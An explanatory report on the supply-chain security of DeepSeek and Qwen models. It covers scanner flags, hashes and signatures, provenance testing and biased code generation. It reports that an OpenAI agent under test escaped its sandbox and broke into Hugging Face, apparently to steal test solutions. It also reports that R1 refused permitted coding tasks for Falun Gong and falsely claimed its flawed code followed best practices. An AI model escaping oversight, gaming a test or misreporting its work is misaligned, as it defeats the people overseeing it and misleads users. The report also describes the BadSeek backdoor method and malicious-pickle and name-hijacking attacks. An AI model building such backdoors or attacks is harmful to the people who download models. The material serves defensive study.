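These repositories are not a random sample, so five flags among eight fine-tuned models are weak evidence of how common flags are. Protect AI counted flags across the whole hub in April 2025 and found them in just under 4% of repositories. All the scans in the table date from 2025, and none covers DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8 or the GGUF conversions that many people download.

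### What the flag says about intent

PAIT-PYTCH-101 is a warning about what a file can do when someone loads it, not a finding that the person who posted it meant harm. PAIT-PKL-101, Protect AI's matching code for ordinary pickles, doesn't establish malice either.

The more serious PyTorch code, PAIT-PYTCH-100, has the verdict "Unsafe" in Protect AI's *ScanMe / Models*, a record for a repository unrelated to DeepSeek or Qwen. The verdict and description are more reliable guides to severity than the code's number. For pickle and PyTorch files, 100 is worse than 101, but in the same record the Keras code ending in 100 is only "Suspicious" and the one ending in 101 is "Unsafe".

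Honest developers have reasons to include code that runs when a model loads. According to JFrog's *PyTorch model with embedded malicious code*, they often bundle a model with setup code that might set environment variables on the user's machine or carry out optimisations. This is correct, though JFrog has an interest in saying so because it has its own scanner.

For fine-tuned models, an "Unsafe" label may come from a file of training settings. Training software often saves these settings in training_args.bin, which is a pickle. In one Hugging Face repository, this file is labeled "Unsafe" while the weight files and tokenizer are labeled "Safe". The label comes with a list of 13 imports, including `DistributedType` from Accelerate, a library for spreading training across several processors. The file isn't needed to run the model.

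A leftover settings file could explain some or all of the five flags in the table, though the records don't identify the file that caused them. Two nearly identical maths models from the account aaabiao are consistent with this explanation. Their names differ only in "think" and "no_think", and the scanner passed one on 2 July and flagged the other on 5 July. The owner may have uploaded the training settings with only one model, or Protect AI may have changed its rules between the two scans. Nothing in either record suggests that the owner planted malware in one of the models, though that is also possible.

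A user can often resolve such a case without special tools. Hugging Face's file list shows which files are pickles and what they import. If the weights are also available as safetensors, the user can download those instead of the pickle. An import such as `posix.system`, which Protect AI used in its demonstration, would be a good reason to avoid the whole repository.

### Lookalikes and confirmed attacks

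To confirm that a repository is malicious, an analyst has to extract the code and show that it does something harmful, such as stealing passwords or giving an outsider control of the machine. Even harmful code may have been posted as a test. Protect AI's altered DeepSeek model contained a pickle that received the most serious verdict, but Protect AI had put it there itself. The company's "Unsafe" labels on early DeepSeek variants are weaker evidence than a confirmed attack, because it said those models could run arbitrary code but did not report what the code did. In their reports on R1, neither Protect AI nor HiddenLayer named a copy that it had confirmed as malicious.

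HiddenLayer warned about typosquatting but did not report a case of it. In typosquatting, an attacker registers a name that people could mistake for a trusted one, such as a name one letter away from deepseek-ai. By the end of January 2025, a search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned more than a thousand models. Martin and colleagues thought many of them were legitimate experiments, but advised users to treat unknown models as potentially malicious.

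R1 was a good target for impostors because its official version needed `trust_remote_code`. A user who followed DeepSeek's instructions but typed the wrong account name would have allowed any Python the impostor had posted to run, even if the weights were genuine. The hub's scanners are weak at judging Python written for a single repository, so checking the account name would have been more useful than checking their label.

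### BadSeek

A copy of a model can be harmful without containing any hostile code. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) introduces BadSeek, which a developer made over a weekend by altering Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's models for writing code. The name is a play on DeepSeek, but the model is unrelated to that company. When BadSeek writes a web page, it inserts a script tag that refers to the developer's own domain. An attacker could use such a tag to run code in every visitor's browser. The developer also showed the same kind of backdoor in a model that sorts dangerous emails from harmless ones. That model confidently classified every email from the developer's domain as safe, even if the contents were malicious.

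BadSeek has the same architecture and tokenizer as the original and runs with the same code. The loading example on its Hugging Face page, *Backdoored Model*, uses Transformers in the ordinary way, without enabling `trust_remote_code`. A file scanner therefore has no hostile code to find. The page's first sentence discloses the backdoor, but anyone who reuploaded the weights could delete that sentence.

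The security writer Schneier (2025) called this "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*. One of his readers objected to calling such models "open source", arguing that published weights are more like machine code than source code. Programmers have tools for turning machine code back into something readable, but BadSeek's developer points out that nothing comparable exists for weights.

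BadSeek is a crude backdoor. Any request for a web page triggers it, so a user who reads the result has a good chance of noticing the extra tag. The developer also found that asking BadSeek for its instructions exposes the backdoor. The developer thinks a more careful attacker could easily remove both weaknesses by training the model to give false answers about its instructions and to activate the backdoor only in one type of application. The harm could also be much harder to see than a script tag. For example, a one-letter typo in the name of a software package would make the user's program install something else. These refinements are plausible, but the developer did not demonstrate them.

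BadSeek shows that someone can put harmful behaviour into valid Qwen weight files. It isn't evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek has done so, and BadSeek's developer writes that nobody knows whether R1 contains a backdoor. This applies most directly to reuploads, since any account can alter a popular model and post it under an innocent-looking name. A user who suspects a copy of Qwen2.5-Coder can compare its files with Alibaba's. But if a developer had put a backdoor into its own first release, there might be no clean version to compare it with.

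## What hashes and signatures prove about a download

The quickest way to compare a suspect file with the official one is to compare their hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Model files usually use SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing a single bit of the file produces a hash with no visible relation to the old one, so comparing hashes can show that two files differ but not by how much.

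To pass off an altered file as the original, an attacker would need the altered file to have the same SHA-256 hash. No shortcut is known, so this would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A dishonest publisher has an easier task because it can design both files, a clean one for the scanners and a backdoored one for the users. That would still take around 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts a second. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so for practical purposes files with the same hash are identical.

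### Checking a Qwen model

Qwen3-4B is a small Qwen model with its weights in three safetensors files. A check goes as follows:

1. The user picks one version of the repository, here the one with the identifier 3101254, and downloads exactly that version. Loading software usually has a `revision` setting for this, and without it the user gets whatever is newest.
2. The user looks up the published hash of each weight file. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3-4B / model-00001-of-00003.safetensors*, the first file is 3.96 GB and its SHA-256 is `328a91d3122359d5547f9d79521205bc0a46e1f79a792dfe650e99fc2d651223`. The third file is only 99.6 MB, and its hash begins with e4bf4369, according to Hugging Face's *Qwen3-4B / model-00003-of-00003.safetensors*.
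3. The user computes the hash of each downloaded file, for example with the Linux command `sha256sum`.
4. The user compares all 64 characters. Checking only the first eight is unsafe, because an attacker can match those in about 4.3 billion attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

If all three hashes match, the user's weights are bit-for-bit identical to the ones Hugging Face lists for that version, so nothing damaged or altered them on the way. This holds even if the files came from a reupload or a colleague's hard drive, as long as the hashes came from the official page. But the match covers only the weights. Someone could still have added an instruction to the chat template, so the user has to check the small files too.

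Hugging Face also shows the word "verified" next to the version identifier, but this doesn't mean that the file comes from the model's developer. The same word appears next to a reupload by danielhanchen in Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-R1 / model-00001-of-000163.safetensors*.

### Matches and mismatches at DeepSeek

Hashes can also show what two models have in common. Martin and colleagues found that three files have identical SHA-256 hashes in the official DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 repositories: the modelling script, the configuration script, and the weight index, which lists which weight file contains each block of numbers. The matches support DeepSeek's claim that R1 has the same architecture as V3, since both models run the same code and divide their weights in the same way.

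Two models can have weight files of the same size but different weights. The first weight file is 5.23 GB in both Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3 / model-00001-of-000163.safetensors* and danielhanchen's copy of R1, but one hash begins with b933b099 and the other with c2388e6b. This is expected, because DeepSeek trained R1 further. The hashes would differ just as much if someone had changed a single number in V3.

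A mismatch isn't proof of tampering either. In May 2026, DeepSeek's page for its V4-Pro repository listed a PDF whose hash began with 8a03dada. A copy of the repository contains a PDF with the same name and size (4.48 MB), but its hash begins with f4cbe4fc, according to Hugging Face's *vector-V4-Pro / DeepSeek_V4.pdf*. DeepSeek most likely replaced the PDF after somebody copied the repository. Users who compare an old copy with the newest official version will often get this kind of false alarm, so the check starts by specifying the version.

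### What a signature adds

A hash identifies a file but not who made it. To show that, a publisher creates a digital signature by signing the file's hash with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't use that key to make a new one.

A toy version of RSA, one of the older signature schemes, shows how this is possible. The publisher multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. The public key consists of 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. (These keys fit together because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20, which is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1).) If the file's hash is 4, the publisher computes

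signature = 4⁷ mod 33 = 16

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The user then computes 16³ mod 33, gets 4, and sees that it matches the hash of the downloaded file. If somebody has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the altered file, an attacker would have to work out the private key, which is easy for anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to factor those in a reasonable time on today's computers.

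### The OpenSSF format

A model consists of many files. If each were signed separately, an attacker could combine validly signed files from different versions or add an unsigned file. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a format that avoids these problems, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signing program hashes every file and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest. It then signs the whole manifest once and stores the result in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

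In a demonstration, Protect AI added a malicious pickle to the folder of a distilled DeepSeek model. If somebody did this to a signed model, verification would fail because the new file isn't in the manifest, even though the hashes of the weight files would still match. IBM therefore tells users of its signed Granite models to make sure, before they verify, that they haven't added, removed or changed any files. An edited chat template would also cause a failure if the manifest included the original.

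The user still has to know whose key it is. OMS lets publishers establish this with either a bare key, which users have to get from a source they trust, or a certificate, which links a key to a name. The publisher can issue the certificate itself or get it from a company's existing certificate system.

Developers can also use Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an online identity, such as an email address. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer or the training software proves its identity through a login provider and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log, so users can still check them after the certificate has expired. Developers therefore don't have to guard a private key for years. Sigstore says that the log keeps a rogue insider from releasing models in a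 company's name, but the log only makes a false signature visible, and somebody at the company has to read it to notice.

Users have to tell the program which identity to expect, which for Granite is an IBM email address and IBM's own login service. Without this step, a signature proves little, because an impostor can validly sign a malicious model under their own name.

### Who signs

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). Its lead developers came from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer, and they later turned its signature format into the OMS specification. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* dates the company's use to March 2025, so NVIDIA presumably began with an earlier version. NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs Granite models but still calls the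 feature experimental.

Google has prototyped automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, developers upload a model as usual and the site signs it under the uploader's identity. This would make signing much more common, because developers wouldn't have to do anything extra. But the signature proves only which account uploaded the model, so if a thief took over the account, the site would sign the thief's files too.

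As of 7 October 2026, neither DeepSeek nor Qwen appears to sign its releases. Neither seems to have announced signing or published a key or signing identity that users could check against. Either developer could have added a signature file to a repository without announcing it, but a signature is of little use to people who don't know which signer to expect. DeepSeek's documentation for V4 refers users to the model's Hugging Face page, so in practice they depend on the hashes there.

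NVIDIA's catalogue entry *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* lists a file named checksums.blake3, dated 30 July 2026, next to the weights. BLAKE3 is a hash function, so the file helps to detect a damaged download, but anyone able to replace the weights could probably replace the checksums too. Even a signature from NVIDIA on a Qwen model would establish only what NVIDIA had published, not that its copy matched Alibaba's.

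### When the published hash is wrong too

If an attacker steals a developer's account and replaces a weight file, Hugging Face computes the hash of the new file and displays it. Everyone who follows the four steps above with the new version then gets a match. The same happens if the attacker controls the site. A hash from the same page as the file can reveal an accident or a bad copy, but not a replacement made by someone who controls the account or the site.

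An attacker may not need to steal an account. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a study for Palo Alto Networks, that anyone can register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. The new owner can then post a malicious model under the old name, and software that fetches the model by name will download the malicious version.

A change in who controls a model's name is easiest to miss after the developer has moved the model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing code keeps working and users have no reason to update it. If the developer then deletes the old account and an attacker registers it, the redirection stops and the same code loads the attacker's model.

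Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They looked for models that the services still listed although the author's account no longer existed. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model with hidden code. When they deployed the models, the code gave them remote access to the machines running the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose names an attacker could register. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks daily for abandoned models and blocks them. They wrote in September 2025 that the general risk remained.

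The accounts deepseek-ai and Qwen are in use, so nobody else can register those names. The danger of someone else taking over a name is greater for the many small accounts that post fine-tuned or quantised copies of DeepSeek and Qwen models, because owners will eventually abandon some of these accounts.

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to specify an exact model version in their code. An attacker's new repository wouldn't contain the old version, so the request should fail instead of loading the wrong model. But this relies on the hub to send the right files for that version. If the hub is compromised, users need hashes that they saved earlier or got elsewhere. Qwen's developers also post official weights on the hub ModelScope, according to a copy of their README on OproAI, so a user can download a file from both hubs and compare the hashes. An attacker would then have to change both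 copies, although someone who had broken into Alibaba's own systems might be able to do that.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an AI agent's ability to find and exploit software flaws when the agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical report, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent got in through the software that processes datasets. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test.

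People who download models mainly need to know whether the agent changed any of them. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces". (Spaces are small applications that run on the site.) It made a stronger claim about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean". The later technical report was firmer about models. It said that the agent accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to the test, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

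The same report revealed that the agent reached Hugging Face's internal network and the systems that manage the company's source code. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent used a shared credential bound to "system:masters", a group with full control over a cluster of servers. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that even if no unauthorised package went out, that doesn't prove the agent was unable to make changes.

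The agent still probably didn't alter a DeepSeek or Qwen model. Doing so wouldn't have helped it with the test, and Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from both its own logs and the agent's. But the reconstruction covers only the actions that the company could recover, and outsiders largely have to trust its account. Users could check a model independently against hashes they had saved before 9 July, but not against hashes they first looked up in August, because an altered file would have come with a matching hash.

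Signatures from the developers would have let anyone run this check. An intruder at Hugging Face could have replaced a model's files but couldn't have signed the new ones without DeepSeek's or Alibaba's private key or login. Automatic signing by the hub, as in the Kaggle prototype, would offer less protection here, since an intruder with enough access might be able to make the hub sign altered files.

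### Valid signatures on harmful models

A valid signature shows who signed a set of files and that nobody has changed them since, but it is not evidence of how the model behaves. The developer of BadSeek, the altered Qwen model that adds a script tag to web pages, could sign it, and every user's check would succeed. If Alibaba or DeepSeek had trained a backdoor into an official model, a valid signature would prove only that users had received the backdoored version the company intended.

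Google writes that, if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised, signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use "guarantees that each model user can trust the model". Someone who worries about what DeepSeek or Alibaba did during training can't rely on this guarantee, because its condition is the very thing they doubt.

Signatures could make security scans more useful. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that publishers rarely tie claims about a model, including scan results, cryptographically to the exact files. If a scanning company signed a report listing the hash of every file, anyone could check whether the report applied to their copy, which is hard to do with Protect AI's records. Google says the companies involved want to extend signing to model cards and evaluation results.

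A scan result applies only to files with the same hash as the scanned file. If a reupload's weight files all match the official ones, a scan of the official weights applies to them too. A verdict on the whole repository applies to the reupload only if every file matches and there are no extra files. A GGUF conversion never matches the original weight files, so it needs its own scan. Showing that it came from Qwen requires comparing the models themselves.

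## Tracing a modified model back to its base

Fine-tuning, merging and quantising all rewrite the weights, so a modified model's hashes won't match any that DeepSeek or Alibaba published. To identify the base model, a user has to rely on what whoever made the modified version says or infer it from the modified model itself.

Identifying a modified model's base matters for security because the model can inherit whatever is wrong with that base. Someone who suspects a fine-tuned model also needs to know its base to get a reference copy for comparison.

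### What makers declare

On Hugging Face, makers can name the base model in a `base_model` field at the top of the model card, the page that describes the model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds the resulting tag on 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%). The other 70.4% include models trained from scratch, which have no base to name, so the share with a missing declaration is smaller by an unknown amount.

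*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) looked at the text of the cards instead. Of more than 800,000 models, about 60% had no card or one with no useful information about the base. Many of the other cards named only the original ancestor. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the immediate parent, which would be about a fifth of all models. For example, if somebody quantises a backdoored fine-tune of Qwen and writes only "Qwen" on the card, the card is true but omits the fine-tune that introduced the backdoor.

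The share of models with a card rose only slightly, from about 64% in the 2024 study to 67% in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). When a card exists, its text is often enough to identify the base model. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 cases with a known base from an existing benchmark that leaves out the part of the card that can hold the `base_model` field. Searching the remaining text for model names found the right base in 54.3% of cases.

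None of these figures shows how often makers lie about a model's base. Makers sometimes have a reason to lie. For example, a startup could fine-tune another company's model and claim to have trained its own, which would let it ignore the original licence. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) uses this as its main example. Somebody planting a backdoor has less need to lie, because naming Qwen as the base makes the model look more trustworthy.

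### Rakuten AI 3.0 and its configuration file

In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The Japanese government had paid part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) said it had developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community", but didn't say whose work it had used.

Users learned from Rakuten AI 3.0's configuration file that it was based on DeepSeek-V3. According to King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), the file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3" and the architecture as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM". It also listed 61 layers and a hidden size (the number of values that represent each token between layers) of 7,168, both the same as in DeepSeek-V3. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion total parameters,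 which also matches V3.

A configuration file describes a model's architecture but not the origin of its weights, so Rakuten could in principle have adopted DeepSeek's design and trained new weights from scratch. The file also can't show which DeepSeek model Rakuten started from, since R1 has the same architecture as V3.

Other evidence makes it very likely that Rakuten used DeepSeek's weights. Rakuten had said it was building on open-source work, and training a model this large from scratch would have been far more expensive than fine-tuning one. After users complained, Rakuten added a file with DeepSeek's copyright notice, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*. The notice might have referred only to code, but Rakuten doesn't seem to have disputed the users' conclusion.

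World Journal also reports that some users had become suspicious because the model mentioned China's claim to the disputed Senkaku (Diaoyu) islands and listed Japanese war crimes. These answers were much weaker evidence than the configuration file, because both subjects are widely discussed and a model not built on a Chinese one could easily have given the same answers.

Rakuten's use of DeepSeek was easy to detect because it left DeepSeek's name in the file. A maker could try to hide its base by renaming the architecture and supplying matching code, but the model's dimensions would still be a clue. Other makers are open about their base or leave it just as easy to find. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* lists two other government-backed models, Singapore's Sea-Lion and one from the Japanese lab Abeja, that are both built on Qwen.

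### ShadowGenes and the computation graph

HiddenLayer's tool ShadowGenes searches a model's computation graph, the map of its operations, for repeated patterns. The search doesn't depend on names, so renaming the architecture wouldn't affect it.

Martin and colleagues tried the method on one of the small models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen on R1's outputs. They used a version converted to ONNX because safetensors files don't contain the full graph. The patterns closely resembled those in Llama, Phi-3, Mistral and Orca, which all come from other developers.

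ShadowGenes examines a model's computational graph, which shows its building blocks but not its weights. Most language models now use similar building blocks, so matching several model families doesn't mean a model descends from all of them. ShadowGenes could expose a file whose architecture is completely different from what its page claims, but it can't distinguish a fine-tune of Qwen from a model trained from scratch with Qwen's design.

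### Comparing outputs

To tell those two apart, researchers have to compare what the models learned. Nikolić and colleagues do this without the weights, so their test also works on a model available only through a company's website.

They give both models the beginning of a sentence, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record the next token each model considers most likely. They avoid beginnings with an obvious continuation, because any two models would agree on those. After $T$ prompts, the similarity is

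$\mu$ = (number of prompts on which the two models chose the same token) / $T$

Unrelated models also agree fairly often. Pairs of original models in one of the study's benchmarks agreed 33% of the time on average, and two sizes of GPT-2 agreed 64% of the time. The test therefore checks whether the suspected parent agrees with the child significantly more often than every model in a control set does.

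Suppose that a mystery model agrees with Qwen on 600 of 1,000 prompts and with the best control on 450. (These numbers are made up.) A standard test for comparing two proportions gives

$z = \dfrac{0.60-0.45}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.525 \times 0.475/1000}} \approx 6.7$

where 0.525 is the average of the two proportions. If the true agreement rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about once in 100 billion tries. With 470 matches instead of 600, $z$ would be only 0.9, and chance would produce such a gap almost one time in five.

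Qwen has to beat every control, and more comparisons mean more chances of a fluke, so the test uses stricter thresholds. With nine controls, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

Nikolić and colleagues ran the test on two sets of models from Hugging Face. The first had 10 original models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, including two from Qwen and one from DeepSeek, and 100 fine-tunes of them. The second had 57 smaller originals, 383 known parent–child pairs and 148 models with no known relative in the set. In the table, precision is the share of claimed parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parents that the test found.

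| Prompts per model | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more true parent models but reduces precision, which is unusual for a statistical test. With enough data, the test detects even slight similarities between models, and some of those come from similar training text rather than from one model being derived from the other.

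The results for the larger models make the test look better than it is, because every fine-tune in that set had its parent among the candidates, so the test never had to handle a model whose parent was missing. Precision also depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four random controls for the smaller models, it fell below 10%, partly because models from the same field, such as medicine, resemble each other more than they resemble general models.

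DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about 400 times as large as the biggest model in the study, so the same error rates may not apply. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the modified model's maker isn't trying to evade the test. A maker who knew about the test could alter the model's outputs to make them less like the parent's.

### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a more powerful test for models whose weights are public, as with anything on Hugging Face. The test relies on the arbitrary order of the units inside a layer. Each layer has thousands of units, each with its own row of weights, and shuffling them doesn't change the model's outputs as long as their connections move with them. There is no reason for two models that started from different random weights to have similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning adjusts the units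 but doesn't move them.

The test goes as follows:

1. Take the same layer from both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the paired rows of weights are as similar as possible overall.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

In a layer with four units, a fine-tune would pair each unit with the same-numbered unit in its base, for a correlation of 1. An unrelated model might pair 1 with 3, 2 with 1, 3 with 4 and 4 with 2, for a correlation of 0. A perfect match could easily occur by chance with four units, but not with thousands.

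Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. For unrelated models compared with Llama 2, the published p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. The test still identified Llemma as related to Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. It did not identify two models as related when the researchers had trained them on the same data from different random starting weights.

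Comparing outputs was less reliable in this study. By one common measure, CodeLlama's outputs were further from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models were, even though CodeLlama is descended from Llama 2. Nikolić and colleagues use a different measure and add controls, so their results don't contradict this, but someone with access to the weights should probably compare those instead.

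The simplest way to hide a model's origin is to shuffle its units after fine-tuning. The model works exactly as before, but its units no longer line up with the parent's. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for this. It pairs the two models' units twice, using a different set of values from the same layer each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't hide the relationship. The test also works on models with different architectures, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like valid p-values.

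Quantising rounds the numbers without moving the units, so both tests should work on a GGUF copy once someone converts it back, though Zhu and colleagues don't report trying this. Merged models are harder because they have more than one parent. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that merging makes methods based on declared family trees unreliable. A newer test, from *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), may suit merged models better. It repeatedly finds a model significantly similar to the suspect and sets it aside, ending with a set meant to contain every true relative at a chosen level of confidence.

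### Huawei's Pangu Pro and Qwen 2.5

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later an anonymous author using the name HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that the model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the paper reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the weights that determine which earlier words the model draws on. It also cited a line in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

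Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It acknowledged using open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked. The paper later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives.

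The copyright line is good evidence that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but Huawei admits using other people's code, and it could have done so without using their weights. The correlation is more relevant but hard to interpret, because it compares how the parameters are distributed. This is much cruder than matching individual units, and similar designs and training methods might produce similar distributions. A correlation of 0.927 would be very strong evidence that Huawei used Alibaba's weights if unrelated models never scored above 0.5, but weak evidence if they often scored 0.9.

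The models' sizes don't settle the question either. HonestAGI thought Huawei had "upcycled" the smaller model, which generally means copying parts of it several times to build a larger model, then training that further. The second test by Zhu and colleagues would be a better way to investigate, because it can compare individual parts of models with different architectures. The case against Rakuten is close to conclusive, but the claim about Pangu Pro is unproven until somebody publishes a result like that.

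### What a model inherits

A fine-tuned model starts with all of its base model's weights. If those weights contain a backdoor, fine-tuning may leave it in place, because ordinary training examples don't include the trigger and so do little to change how the model responds to it.

In distillation, by contrast, the developer trains one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student never receives the teacher's weights, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly count the two as independent. If a teacher diverts payments only for "Halden Freight", and nobody mentions that company while collecting the answers, none of the answers will show the fraud.

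DeepSeek's distilled R1 models are also fine-tunes, which the name "distilled" can obscure. Those based on Qwen started with Qwen's weights and were trained on answers generated by R1. A backdoor in Qwen could have survived in the weights. Protect AI warns that a distilled model can inherit a backdoor from the larger model, but a backdoor in R1 would have had to pass through the training answers, which is probably a harder route.

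In July 2026 CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, reported an experiment on whether a student model picks up censorship from the model whose outputs it is trained on. CTGT trained a student on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and gave both models 152 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four American companies judged the answers. Semafor reports that the DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the student said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT had suspected that the student would pick up some of the censorship even from answers on other subjects, but found that it didn't.

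The experiment covers one teacher and one student, and CTGT doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. The student may have had little censorship to copy, because CTGT designed it for financial reasoning and most of its training answers may have been about topics like option prices. A student trained on thousands of DeepSeek's answers about Chinese politics might reproduce the censorship. The result also can't be applied to fine-tunes of DeepSeek's own weights, which CTGT didn't test.

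The experiment doesn't show whether distillation also removes backdoors, because V4 Flash had no known backdoor to pass on to the student. Backdoors are also much harder to check for than censorship. Anyone can ask about Tiananmen Square, but a tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could ask the student thousands of questions without setting it off. To measure how often backdoors survive distillation, researchers would have to plant some in a teacher, train students on its answers and then try the triggers on those students.

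## Tests of whether the models write worse code for some users or topics

Testers who don't know a backdoor's trigger can try to guess it. Two American firms, the security company CrowdStrike and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, guessed that a Chinese model might write less secure code for China's critics or the US government than for other users, and tested for this.

Testers give the model a programming task and a system prompt that states who the code is for, then change only the customer and compare how often the code has a security flaw. Storing a password safely works the same way for a church as for a bank, so an unbiased model should make mistakes equally often for both. Models answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers repeat every prompt and compare averages.

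### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) used 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The company added a type of customer, a political phrase or both to the end of a plain system prompt, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each model received 30,250 prompts, five for each combination of the 50 tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt.

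A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator graded 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale, and the two agreed on whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when no customer was named, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The rate rose by about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. Most of the code for Tibet still passed. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but it published no rates for those.

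CrowdStrike compared R1 with two unnamed Western open models. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) reports a baseline of 16% for one of them. CrowdStrike doesn't report how the political phrases changed these models' code. This is a serious gap, because the same rise in a Western model would mean that the effect had little to do with China.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while the Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning trace, the text it produces before an answer, often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike tested the raw model rather than DeepSeek's app, so it concluded that the refusals come from the weights.

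Some of the flaws were serious. When CrowdStrike asked R1 for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, the code had secret values written directly into it, handled user data insecurely and wasn't valid PHP, yet R1's output included a claim that it followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, R1 built a website for a Uyghur group and left the admin panel open to anyone. Its website for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

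CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply could have taught it to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad things in general. CrowdStrike suggests that this may be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow makes it behave badly elsewhere, but says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

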